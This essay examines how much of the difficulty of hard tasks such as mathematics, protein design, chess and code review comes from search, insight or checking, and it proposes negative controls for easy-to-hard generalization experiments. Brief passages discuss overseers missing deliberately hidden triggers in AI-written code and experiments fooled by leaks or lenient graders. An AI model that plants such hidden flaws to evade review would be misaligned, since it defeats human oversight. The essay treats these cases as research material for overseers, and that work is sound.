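Budgets like these rule out blind search. A short proof might be 5,000 tokens long. Even if only one token in ten left a choice between two plausible continuations, there would be 2⁵⁰⁰ possible drafts, but 20 million tokens are only enough to write 4,000 of them. The model must have had good ways of distinguishing promising lines of argument from hopeless ones. This is strong evidence for premise 3 for the problems it solved.

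Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, and most of the others are general proofs. A counterexample is the kind of mathematical result most like a found key, because a single object can refute a general claim, though constructing that object may also take an idea.

Mathematicians found both old and new ideas in the model's solutions. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a trick Sauer had used several times, which replaces a curved space with a related object from another branch of mathematics. The trick appeared in the solutions to two problems that Sauer considered as far apart as problems can be. That closely fits the definition of an insight, and the model could have read about the trick in published papers.

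The most celebrated result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the interesting zeros lie on the center line of a strip one unit wide. Mathematicians could previously exclude zeros only from a narrowing sliver at the strip's edges, but the October proof excludes them from an eighth of the strip on each side. Leech and colleagues report that the paper proves a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. One reaction they cite was that there was "nothing much" original in it. Another mathematician, Calegari, called it a very strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without the full hypothesis.

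The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture seems to contain something newer. The conjecture implies that many optimization problems are hard even to approximate. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had long worked toward a proof, read the paper on the night of its release. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes Moshkovitz describing "a completely new bizarre code", built recursively and unlike the two codes specialists already used. Moshkovitz still suspects that there is a proof with a more natural code.

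Some of the new results helped with others. Four other papers in the release cite the zeta-function proof. The release also contains a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. That proof depends on two other new results in the release. Aaronson expects that mathematicians who understood the papers' ideas could do many new things with them.

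This is weaker support for premise 4, which says that easy tasks with reliable labels contain a useful part of the same structure. The papers do not show which of the model's abilities came from easy problems and which from reading advanced research.

The model produced no result on more than 3,600 problems. Some may need an insight that nobody has had, and some may have no short solution. One failed attempt is weak evidence that a problem has no short solution. The full Riemann hypothesis was still open after the October release, but Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it the following month.

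### Reading the statement instead of the proof

Mathematical proofs became much easier to check during 2026. In February, OpenAI ran a model on First Proof, a set of ten unpublished research problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that the correctness of such proofs "is hard to establish without expert review". The company had trouble with this itself, first saying that its model had solved six problems and later withdrawing the claim for one of them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*.

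OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* appeared later that year, with a Lean certificate for each result. The tokens used to find the ten solutions cost about $2,000 in total. According to Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), by November any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model could verify their own papers in Lean.

With a Lean certificate, a computer can reject a bad proof without anyone understanding it, much as it can reject a wrong factor. But a person still has to check that the formal statement means what the paper claims. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. The statement is false, though it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³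 = 0³. Lean accepts it as well formed but would reject any attempted proof, which would expose the mistake. If a misstatement happened to be true and easy to prove, Lean would accept the proof and the mistake would not come to light.

How much a person has to read varies a great deal:

| Statement | Code on which its meaning depends |
|---|---|
| No zeros of the zeta function in the outer eighths of the strip | Nine lines, plus the standard library's definition of the function |
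| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of definitions |
| Hodge conjecture (the statement only) | More than 10,000 lines |

Kevin Buzzard, who runs the Xena site, had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions in the second row. The length of the proof matters much less to a human reader. Anthropic used Claude to cut the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Mowshowitz, and nobody has to read either version to trust it. Checking very long proofs does require powerful computers. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory while checking Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he finished on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores.

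Many of the October papers still need human referees. A few days after the release, Leech and colleagues counted complete certificates for 42 percent of the results. A month later, Xena found that around 45 percent of the papers had at least some Lean code, but that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not even state the main theorem. One of the 38 is an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, for which the code covers only a corollary. OpenAI withdrew three papers, none of which had Lean code, and repaired 14 proofs. Henry Wilton, who cares about more than a dozen of the problems, told Proofs and Prompts that going through their proofs would take months. However, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts worked through the zeta-function proof within two weeks.

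A structureless problem could therefore represent the checking of certified mathematics fairly well, since checking is exact and takes little effort once people agree on the statement. It represents very little of the work of finding the proof, which depended on ideas.

### Three hundred proteins

Designing a protein involves more trial and error. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described an attempt to make small proteins that bind to chosen targets. GPT-6.2 designed shapes to fit five target proteins, and specialized models then supplied the sequences of amino acids and chose which designs to test. A partner company made 322 of them. Laboratory tests detected binding for 35, or 10.9 percent, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), which compares this with 19 percent in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized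 design program. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) breaks the successes down by target:

| Target | Designs that bound |
|---|---|
| IL-17A | 18 |
| VEGF-A | 8 |
| PD-L1 | 5 |
| IL-7Rα | 3 |
| TrkA | 1 |

At a success rate of 10.9 percent, testing 20 designs gives a 90 percent chance of finding at least one that binds. The chances were worse for some targets. If the 322 designs were split evenly among the targets, TrkA had one success in about 64 designs, and testing 20 would find a binder only about 27 percent of the time.

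Most of the search was over before the laboratory work began. A protein of 60 amino acids has 20⁶⁰ possible sequences, or about 10⁷⁸, and few of them are useful. *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library* (Keefe and Szostak, 2001) estimated that one random protein in 10¹¹ binds ATP, a small molecule that cells use to carry energy. Binding a particular protein is a different task, so the comparison is loose, but going from one in 10¹¹ to one in nine removes nearly all of the search. Starting from a protein known to bind removes even more. When GPT-6.2 redesigned the binding loops of small antibodies, 128 of 182 versions bound, and 179 of 272 redesigned fragments of therapeutic antibodies still bound.

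Nobody knows how much of the remaining failure is learnable. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on a computer benchmark for building proteins around a required feature, while a newer internal model succeeded with 43.7 percent of its designs, compared with 27.8 percent for RFdiffusion. If that improvement also appears in the laboratory, some of the failures that looked like bad luck in the first experiment were due to missing insight.

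A binding test is quick compared with a research project, but a design that passes it can still fail later, more expensive tests. oaoage notes that tests of specificity, stability, biological activity and safety come after the binding test.

Each guess at a 3-bit hash target has a one in eight chance of matching, which is close to the odds in the laboratory. But the hash target would leave out whatever the models had learned that made those odds so good.

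Both cases come from parts of science where someone can eventually tell whether an answer is right. The work that most worries Bowkis and colleagues, such as combining many studies into one estimate, has no certificate and no binding test. There is almost no evidence about how the difficulty of that work divides into search, insight and checking.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Strategy is harder to study because companies and armies seldom face the same decision twice. Chess is the usual substitute. OpenAI's researchers found that practice on easy chess puzzles helped models with moderately harder ones but not with the hardest. Another group asked whether some of a strong chess program's advantage over strong players comes from ideas that people could learn.

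Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They looked for directions in the network's internal activity that separated the lines of play it chose from those it rejected, and called each direction a concept. They kept only concepts that met two conditions. First, a weaker version of the network had to be able to learn the concept. To test this, they trained it on positions that showed the concept strongly, then checked whether it chose AlphaZero's moves more often in other such positions. Second, the concept had to be novel, meaning that AlphaZero's games expressed it better than human games did.

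Four grandmasters then solved a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new positions based on the same concepts. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves in the new positions than in the first set. The solutions gave only moves and variations, with no explanation in words.

This suggests that part of the gap between the players and the program was missing insight, and that a few examples could supply some of it. If the program's only advantage had been calculating further, seeing its solutions to some positions would hardly have helped the players with others. But the study was small, with four players and a few dozen positions each. It also had no comparison group, so ordinary practice may explain part of the gain.

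The scores also measured agreement with AlphaZero. Nobody has proved which move is best in a complicated middlegame position, so the researchers had to treat the stronger player's choice as the right answer. An overseer of a system more capable than people would face the same problem, with less reason to trust the system than the researchers had to trust AlphaZero.

### Moves that nobody can explain

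For chess positions with few pieces, the right answer is known. An endgame table lists every legal arrangement of certain pieces along with its result under perfect play. A computer builds the table backward. It first marks all checkmates, then every position from which a player can move into one of them, then every position in which all the opponent's moves lead to a position already marked as won. It repeats this until it can mark no new positions, and any position left unmarked is a draw.

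In 1991 Lewis Stiller used this method on endings with six pieces, including a rook and knight against two knights. From the hardest winning position, the stronger side needs 243 perfect moves to force checkmate or a decisive capture. The chess writer Tim Krabbé played through the solution and found the moves incomprehensible. In *Stiller's Monsters or Perfection in Chess*, he wrote that a grandmaster would handle such an ending no better than someone who had learned the game the day before. Later seven-piece tables contain a forced checkmate that takes 549 moves.

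These endings seem to have the features of a structureless problem, at least for human players. The search is enormous, and no known idea shortens it. Individual entries are also easy to check, because a position won in n moves must have a move after which every reply leads to a win in at most n − 1. A person can confirm each step of the 243-move solution without understanding why it works.

The tables do have some structure. The grandmaster John Nunn wrote several books of practical advice based on tables for endings with five pieces or fewer. The tables also compress well. Lichess, a chess website, puts the number of legal seven-piece positions at about 424 trillion and the size of the complete tables at about 18 terabytes, or roughly a third of a bit per position. Random results, with wins, draws and losses equally likely, would need about 1.6 bits each. Some of the saving comes from positions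 where one side is hopelessly behind, so the compression is little evidence of structure in the endings that baffled Krabbé.

For a player without a computer, a structureless problem could thus represent a few long chess endings well, but much less of the middlegame. Extending this to business or war takes guesswork. Chess has fixed rules and no hidden information, and a program can practice over millions of games. A company considering a merger has one attempt, and it may never learn what would have happened otherwise. No study comparable to the one with grandmasters has measured how much of the difficulty of such decisions comes from the need for insight, though the decisions are plainly very hard to check.

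### Finding flaws in code

If a code reviewer says that a certain input crashes a program, anyone can check by running the program on that input. Code review also depends on claims that no input crashes the program, which are harder to check because even a billion runs may miss an input that does.

People are unreliable at finding flaws even in small programs. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013) paid 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security flaws. None of them found all seven, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more that did not exist.

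Language models have been competitive with human code reviewers for some time. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors insert subtle errors into code, a method Leike later called tampering. A model trained to write critiques caught more of these errors than people paid to review the code. On errors that models had made naturally, evaluators preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time. The model also reported more nonexistent problems than the human reviewers did, but teams of a person and a model reported fewer than the model alone.

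A larger test ended in August 2025, when the US research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. The organizers planted flaws in widely used open-source software, and automated systems had to find and repair them. Together the finalists found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organizers had not planted, so skill with planted flaws carried over at least partly to natural ones. Current models are considerably stronger than those in either test, so these results are best read as a lower limit on what current models can find.

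Many flaws follow patterns that a reviewer can learn. Heartbleed, which exposed secrets on a large share of the world's web servers and went unnoticed for two years, was a missing length check. An attacker could send a server a short message, claim that it was 64 kilobytes long, and receive it back along with whatever lay next to it in the server's memory. A reviewer who understands this mistake can look for it in thousands of other programs by checking whether they use a length supplied by the sender without verifying it. Problems without structure don't allow this kind of insight.

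Other flaws appear only when several conditions occur together. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, examined failure records to see how many conditions each failure needed. In a NASA database system, 67 percent of the failures needed only one input or setting, 93 percent needed no more than two, and 98 percent needed no more than three. In the other systems they studied, no failure needed more than six.

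That makes most interactions much easier to find than a hash input. A program with 50 on/off settings has about 10¹⁵ configurations, but a flaw that needs six particular settings appears, on average, in one of every 64 random configurations. This comparison may be too optimistic, since nobody can count the conditions for failures that have not yet happened.

Timing can make an interaction rarer. Dirty COW, a flaw that remained in the Linux kernel from 2007 to 2016, required two operations to overlap at exactly the wrong moment. Ordinary use almost never caused this, but an attacker who knew which operations to combine could repeat them in a loop until it worked. The flaw lasted that long mostly because people hadn't thought of combining those operations.

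Some flaws do contain a cryptographic problem. In 2024 the engineer Andres Freund discovered a backdoor hidden in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems use. The backdoor ran only commands signed with its maker's secret key, so a tester sending random commands would have had to forge a signature to trigger it, which is practically impossible. Freund found the backdoor because he noticed that logging in took about half a second longer than usual and traced the delay to its source. A debate in which neither side can find the false step is worse for an overseer because it offers no such indirect evidence.

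### What a proof about a program covers

Formal verification can make it possible to check that no input causes a certain failure. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs it had found. Such work used to be slow. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years.

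Each test covers one input, whereas a proof can cover them all. A 20-byte input has 2¹⁶⁰ possible values, far too many to test, but a proof that none of them causes a memory error makes the search unnecessary. Where such proofs are available, the hardest part of code review becomes reading the specification rather than finding a rare bad input. The specification may be misstated, as the Fermat theorem was.

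One of the project's results shows how much a guarantee's coverage depends on its wording. It guarantees that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V processors cannot crash with a memory error if they run in a single thread and the input stays below a set size. A guarantee of this form would not cover a flaw like Dirty COW, which needs two things to happen at once. It also would not reveal a login program that accepts one secret extra password, because such a program can be free of memory errors.

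A hash target built into the code would also prevent a proof of this kind. Suppose a program performs an unsafe operation only when the SHA-256 hash of its input equals a fixed 256-bit string. Proving the program safe would require showing that no permitted input has that hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to do that for inputs of ordinary length. But the failed proof would reveal the unsafe operation, and a developer could delete it without knowing whether any input triggers it.

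A structureless problem can therefore represent the search for a rare trigger, which matters most when flaws are deliberately hidden, but it captures little of the skill needed to find recurring mistakes. How common hidden flaws are in AI-written code is an open question, and the available counts include only flaws that somebody eventually found.

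## Whether cryptographic problems can serve as negative controls

A cryptographic problem can help catch a mistake in an experiment even if it is a poor model of code review. If a laboratory reports that a model trained only on easy problems became better at hard ones, it can rerun the experiment on problems where training on easy examples cannot help with hard ones. If the score on the hard problems still rises, the cause is something other than easy-to-hard generalization.

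### What a control has to share with the real test

Epidemiologists rely on negative controls because they often cannot run experiments. Older people who get a flu vaccine die less often in winter than those who don't, but frail people may be less likely to get one. In 2006 Lisa Jackson and colleagues compared the two groups before the flu season began, when the vaccine could not yet have saved anyone from flu. The vaccinated group already had a much lower death rate, so part of the apparent benefit in winter probably came from differences in health.

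Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen popularized the term "negative control" for such comparisons in 2010. As Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) explain in *Negative controls and how to use them*, a valid control has to meet two conditions:

1. The treatment under study has no effect on it.
2. It shares the sources of error that might distort the real result.

Deaths before the flu season meet both conditions, because the vaccine could not affect them but the frailty of the unvaccinated patients could. Deaths among people in another country would meet only the first condition, because neither the vaccine nor the patients' frailty could affect them.

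Researchers often neglect the second condition. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, in which only 4.3 percent explained why the control should share the errors of the main comparison. They write that a control can show nothing even though the main result is wrong, because the sample is too small, two errors cancel out, or the control misses one of the errors. They advise researchers to decide beforehand what will count as a null result, and add that a positive control may be better at detecting errors that shrink an effect. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) warn in *Negative controls* that a control can also show a false effect for reasons that do not apply to the main comparison.

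Cryptography gives unusually good reason to believe the first condition holds. If the hash function is sound, practice on 10-bit targets cannot teach a model to solve 60-bit targets with fresh secrets. The second condition is harder to meet because a hash target has little in common with a question about physics.

### Random labels and random tags

Machine-learning researchers have built controls by replacing something meaningful with something random. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang and colleagues gave a random label to every training image in standard datasets. Neural networks still learned the training labels perfectly with the same training settings. On new images from CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, their error rate was 90 percent, the same as guessing.

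The experiment with random labels ruled out a popular explanation of why large networks do well on new data, which is that they can represent only simple patterns. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that networks with this limit would have failed to fit the random labels during training. The networks fitted the labels easily, so a perfect training score does not show whether a network has learned a real pattern.

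*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) applies negative controls to probes of a model's internal activity. A probe that labels words as nouns or verbs may be reading grammatical information from that activity, or it may have learned the labels from its own training examples. The control assigns each word a random tag and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. Since the tags have nothing to do with grammar, a probe that predicts them well must have memorized them. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.

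Later researchers found problems with this control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a new kind of probe that scored 74.48 percent on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this was the least selective probe in the study, although other tests indicated the opposite. The researchers traced the contradiction to the assumption that a language model's internal activity cannot help with a random task. A random tag depends only on which word it belongs to, so a probe can easily look up the tag if the model's internal activity identifies the word.

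*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random control task does not resemble language. In real English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control it always has the same tag. The best solution to the control is pure memorization, which is a poor solution to the real task. Much the same objection could apply to hash targets.

### Rewards decided by coin toss

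The most surprising precedent is *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which used reinforcement learning to train models on mathematics problems, with each reward decided by a coin toss. The rewards contained no information about which answers were right, yet the accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rose by 21.4 percentage points from a baseline of 49.4 percent on the MATH-500 test. Rewarding correct answers raised its accuracy by 29.1 points. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from random rewards or got worse.

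Shao and colleagues found that the Qwen model wrote computer code in 65 percent of its answers, even though it couldn't run it, and that these answers were more often correct. After training with random rewards, the model wrote code in more than 90 percent of its answers. Making it begin with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training. So most of the improvement from training seems to have come from the model using an existing habit more often.

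It is less clear how random rewards could strengthen a good habit. One possible explanation is clipping, a rule in the training algorithm that limits how far the probability of a word can rise in one step. With a limit of 20 percent, a probability of 50 percent can rise to 60 percent, but a probability of 1 percent can rise only to 1.2 percent. This favors whatever the model already tends to do. The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* gives clipping as the explanation.

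In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conclude that random rewards helped the Qwen model retrieve test answers it had memorized. When they showed Qwen the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model. It could not do this at all on a newer set of problems. The researchers then generated fresh arithmetic problems, on which correct rewards produced steady gains and random rewards produced no reliable gains.

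Other experiments do not fit either explanation well. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated that the effect of clipping is too small to guide learning, and they found similar gains in models outside the Qwen family. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, also saw gains on newly generated problems, which the model could not have memorized. In one test they replaced the mathematics questions in the training data with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem. Training with random rewards raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5 to 68.5 percent in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23 percent. They think training can bring out abilities a model has but does not fully use, provided something in the prompt calls for them.

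The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Random rewards are still a useful control. Whichever explanation is right, a large gain by this Qwen model on MATH-500 is weak evidence that a training method taught it any mathematics.

### Whether anyone has used cryptography this way

None of the easy-to-hard studies discussed earlier used cryptographic problems as a negative control, and no other published study seems to have done so. *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) provides a collection made for this kind of research, but it consists of running totals, mazes and chess puzzles. All three have a procedure or concepts that a model might learn from easy cases.

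Of those studies, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* comes closest to having a control. It used trivially simple examples in the same format as the real questions to test whether the format alone explains the gain, but this check cannot detect leaked or memorized answers.

Related work has used cryptography only as a theoretical extreme. *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2019) uses hash functions to illustrate observations that hide important information, and pseudorandom functions to illustrate environments that are hard to predict. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses encryption to show that a model can be well calibrated and still have to give wrong answers because it cannot decrypt the message. Neither paper uses such problems to check an experiment.

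### Hash targets with a known failure rate

An experimenter can calculate how often a model should solve a hash target by luck. If the target has k bits and the model can test q different guesses, it succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − 2^−k)^q.

The part in brackets is the chance that one guess misses, and raising it to the power q gives the chance that all q guesses miss. A language model cannot reliably compute SHA-256 without a tool, so the experimenter would supply one that hashes one guess at a time and stops after 256. The table compares a model that uses all 256 guesses on different inputs with one that repeats guesses and tests only 64 different inputs.

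| Target length (bits) | Success with 64 different guesses | Success with 256 different guesses | Expected successes in 1,000 trials with 256 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 22% | 63% | 633 |
| 12 | 1.6% | 6.1% | 61 |
| 16 | 0.10% | 0.39% | 3.9 |
| 20 | 0.006% | 0.024% | 0.24 |
| 24 | 0.0004% | 0.0015% | 0.015 |

If practice on 8-bit targets stops a model from repeating guesses, its success rate at 12 bits could quadruple even if the experiment is sound. Experimenters should therefore predict that easy training will not raise the success rate above the value in the 256-guess column. If they predicted no gain at all, they would mistake this improvement for a flaw in the experiment.

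At 24 bits, even a large improvement in guessing is too small to detect, so almost any success is suspicious. The chance of one or more successes in 1,000 trials is about 1.5 percent, and the chance of two or more is about 1 in 9,000. The experimenter could decide in advance to repeat the test after one success and search for a fault after two. This rule would almost certainly catch a bug that put the answer into 1 percent of the prompts, assuming the model used the answer. If the bug affected only one prompt in 1,000, the rule would catch it 26 percent of the time, so detecting a small leak requires more trials.

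When a model appears to solve more targets than expected, the size of the excess can help locate the fault. For example, if the marking script mistakenly compared only the first 8 bits, the model would appear to solve 63 percent of 24-bit targets, the same rate as for 8-bit targets.

The assumed limit on guesses has to match what the model can actually do. If the model can write and run its own code, it might test a billion inputs, about 60 times as many as it needs on average for a 24-bit target. It would then solve nearly every problem, and the control would fail even though nothing was wrong with the training. Each doubling of the number of guesses requires one more bit in the target to keep the success rate the same. With a billion guesses and 60-bit targets, the chance of any success in 1,000 trials is about one in a million.

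A program that stored the results of a million hashes during training could look up an answer for about 6 percent of random 24-bit targets. To prevent this, the setter can give each target its own random prefix and ask for an input that produces the required bits when placed after the prefix. Results stored for other prefixes are then useless. The setter can still plant an answer by choosing the prefix and the secret input before computing the target.

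The full hash function is also a safer control than a weakened one. *Using fuzzy bits and neural networks to partially invert few rounds* (2019) reports that small networks could sometimes reverse a single round of SHA-1 but failed as the number of rounds grew. Today's models are far better at attacking weakened hash functions, so success on one might come from a newly found shortcut rather than a fault in the experiment.

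### When hard training cannot help either

The share of the supervision gap recovered, which is the gain from easy training divided by the gain from hard training, is a poor measure for the hash control. When every secret is fresh, training on either 8-bit or 24-bit targets doesn't help, so the untrained, easy-trained and hard-trained models should all score close to zero. Both gains are then about zero, and their ratio is effectively undefined.

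In practice, the result depends on luck. Suppose each model attempts 1,000 targets. If the easy-trained and hard-trained models each solve one and the untrained model solves none, the share recovered is 100 percent, so a control meant to show no transfer would appear to show perfect transfer. If instead only the untrained model solved one, both gains would be negative and the share would again be 100 percent.

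Reporting the three success rates is enough to catch a leak or a marking error. But a score of zero could also mean that the training never happened, perhaps because the program loaded the wrong file or saved the original model. The experimenter can rule this out only if the hard-trained model does visibly better than the untrained one, which is impossible in a problem family where even a solver with hard labeled examples can find no structure.

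### A control with two secret tables

One can repair the design by giving up the computational hardness and keeping the hidden key. Nobody appears to have tested the following proposal. The setter independently assigns each of the 26 letters a random secret value from 0 to 9. For an easy question, a model must give the value of one letter or the sum of two, and for a hard question, the sum of eight different letters. The setter tells every model these rules but not the values.

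The setter makes two such tables, table A for the easy training questions and table B for the hard questions used in training and testing. The letters B, D, F, H, K, M, R and T might add up to 35 in table A and 52 in table B. Learning table A perfectly gives a model no information about table B.

Training on hard problems can help because about thirty varied sums of eight letters normally contain enough information to work out the whole table of letter values by solving linear equations. A network trained by gradient descent will probably need many more sums, and the experimenter should check that it learns them. Using ordinary whole-number addition avoids the wraparound that makes modular equations hard for networks.

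A model without the table can still guess 36, the most likely sum of eight random digits. This guess is right 4.8 percent of the time, and no strategy can do better on average over many tables. Guessing may do better on a single table by chance, so the experimenter should repeat the test with perhaps twenty fresh pairs. Easy training might also teach a model that 36 is the best guess, just as practice on short hash targets might teach it not to repeat itself. To avoid mistaking this for transfer, the experimenter can tell every model, including the untrained one, to guess 36 when it does not know the values.

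A third training condition provides the positive control, with easy questions from table B. The model can then learn the values of single letters and add them up in the hard questions. The scores in this table are invented:

| Training questions | Role in the experiment | Score on hard questions from table B | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | 5% | not applicable |
| Easy, from table A | Negative control | 5% | 0% |
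| Easy, from table B | Positive control | 85% | 94% |
| Hard, from table B | Best possible training | 90% | 100% |

The denominator is now 85 percentage points, so one or two lucky answers hardly change the result. If easy training on table A raised the score well above 5 percent, the experimenter would look for a repeated random seed, a mix-up between the files or a marking error. If easy training on table B failed to raise the score, the cause might be too little training or a model that had learned the letters but could not add eight numbers. Parity would be a worse positive control, because a network can learn the hidden positions from easy inputs and still answer hard ones no better than chance.

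This control works because the two secrets are independent. It does not need a one-way function or any unproven assumption, so finding a new shortcut would not undermine it. The only part taken from cryptography is the practice of planting a random key.

### Why a clean result can mislead

Hash targets and letter sums may be too different from the questions of interest to be useful negative controls. A real task may have long prompts in ordinary English, draw on knowledge the model already has, and need a person or another model to judge the answer. A hash target has none of these features, so it cannot reveal any error that depends on them. It therefore meets the first condition that Lipsitch and his co-authors set for a negative control, but fails much of the second.

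An experimenter who had trained the Qwen model in 2025 and checked the method with hash targets would have found nothing wrong, because the model had memorized no answers to fresh targets and writing imitation code would not have helped it guess them. Yet the random-reward experiments show that its MATH-500 score would have risen by more than 20 points even with rewards that contained no information. Wu and colleagues' results on fresh arithmetic illustrate the problem, since random rewards had no reliable effect there.

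The objection is right about clean results. For example, suppose an experimenter thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a fault explains her main finding, and that a hash control would catch half of such faults. After a clean result, the chance of a fault falls to about 11 percent. If the control would catch only a tenth of them, the chance falls only to about 18 percent. Nobody has measured how common different faults are in easy-to-hard experiments, so it is hard to say which figure is more realistic.

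A failed control is much more informative than a passed one. A model that solves dozens of 24-bit targets with 256 guesses each has found an answer or a loophole somewhere, and if the main experiment runs on the same code, its result is suspect too. A control can therefore catch more problems when it shares more of the experiment. The experimenter should use the same program to load the data, build the prompts, train the model and mark the answers, rather than write a separate script for the control. Questions from the letter tables can also be multiple choice if the main experiment's questions are.

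### Scrambling the labels of the real task

Another way to meet the second condition is to keep the real questions but make their labels uninformative. The experimenter trains one copy of the model on easy questions with correct answers and another on the same questions with the answers shuffled, then tests both on the real hard questions. Both copies see the same format and subject matter, and the same grader marks their answers. If the copy trained on shuffled answers improves almost as much as the other, the correct labels contributed little to the improvement.

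Shao and colleagues ran a similar experiment, replacing correct rewards with random ones, though they did not separate easy questions from hard ones. Applied to their figures, the supervision-gap formula gives a recovery of 74 percent for random rewards (21.4 of 29.1 points), which is within the range that Hase and colleagues usually found for easy examples. The two experiments used different models and methods, so this does not show that the easy examples were useless. It does show that training can recover a high share of the gap even when the training signal contains no information about the answers.

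A low baseline could produce the same pattern. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued that reinforcement learning should at least beat simple prompting with a few examples, which requires no training, before anyone credits it with improving reasoning. Wu and colleagues found that the standard chat format greatly reduced the Qwen model's accuracy before training, so part of its later gain came from adapting to the format. A model trained on scrambled labels also adapts to the format, so it is a fairer baseline than an untrained model.

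How the labels are scrambled matters. Labels that are always wrong still carry information, because they rule out the right answer and may be close to it. Shao and colleagues suggest this as one reason why rewarding only wrong answers raised accuracy by 24.1 points. With four options, properly shuffled labels should be right about a quarter of the time.

Two kinds of scrambling can also help. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether an internal state from a model's written reasoning will help the model recover the correct answer. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well by recognizing only a state's position. One control gave all states at the same position the same random label, to test how much a probe could achieve this way. The other shuffled the real labels among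 states at the same position, which kept the success rate at each position but removed any link between the labels and particular states.

The real probes beat the second control in all 50 cases. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their average advantage was 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model. An easy-to-hard experiment could similarly shuffle labels within each subject. If most chemistry questions had the answer "yes", a model trained on the shuffled labels could still learn that, so only the gain beyond that model's would count as evidence of something more.

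Training on scrambled labels can itself change a model, however. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that image networks first trained on random labels sometimes learned a later task better and sometimes worse. In a language model, a few thousand wrong answers might damage what the model already knew. The correctly trained copy would then look good by comparison even if it had learned nothing, so the experimenter also needs to compare both copies with the original model.

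### Which faults each control would expose

Cryptographic controls may catch some leaks that scrambling the labels misses. Suppose some hard test questions were accidentally included in the easy training set. The copy trained on correct labels can memorize their answers, but the copy trained on scrambled labels is given wrong ones, so its score stays low and the leak looks like genuine learning from labels. A hash control might reveal the leak if the shared code caused it, for example by reusing a random seed when dividing the questions into sets.

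The table lists common faults and whether each control is likely to expose them. The entries are inferences from how the controls work, and the first two columns assume that the control and the main experiment use the same code.

| Fault | Fresh hash targets | Two letter tables | Scrambled labels in the real task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt or a readable file contains the answer | Yes | Yes | No, since every copy can benefit |
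| The marking script accepts wrong answers | Yes | Yes | No, since every score rises |
| Test questions are also in the training set | Only if the shared code put them there | Only if the shared code put them there | No, scrambling hides it |
| The model memorized the test before the experiment | No | No | Often |
| The untrained model loses marks for format | No | No | Often |
| The trained model gets far more guesses than it should | Yes | No | Sometimes |
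| The grader prefers a confident style | No, the marking is exact | No, the marking is exact | Often, if training also teaches the style |
| The training had no effect | No | Yes, the positive control fails | No |

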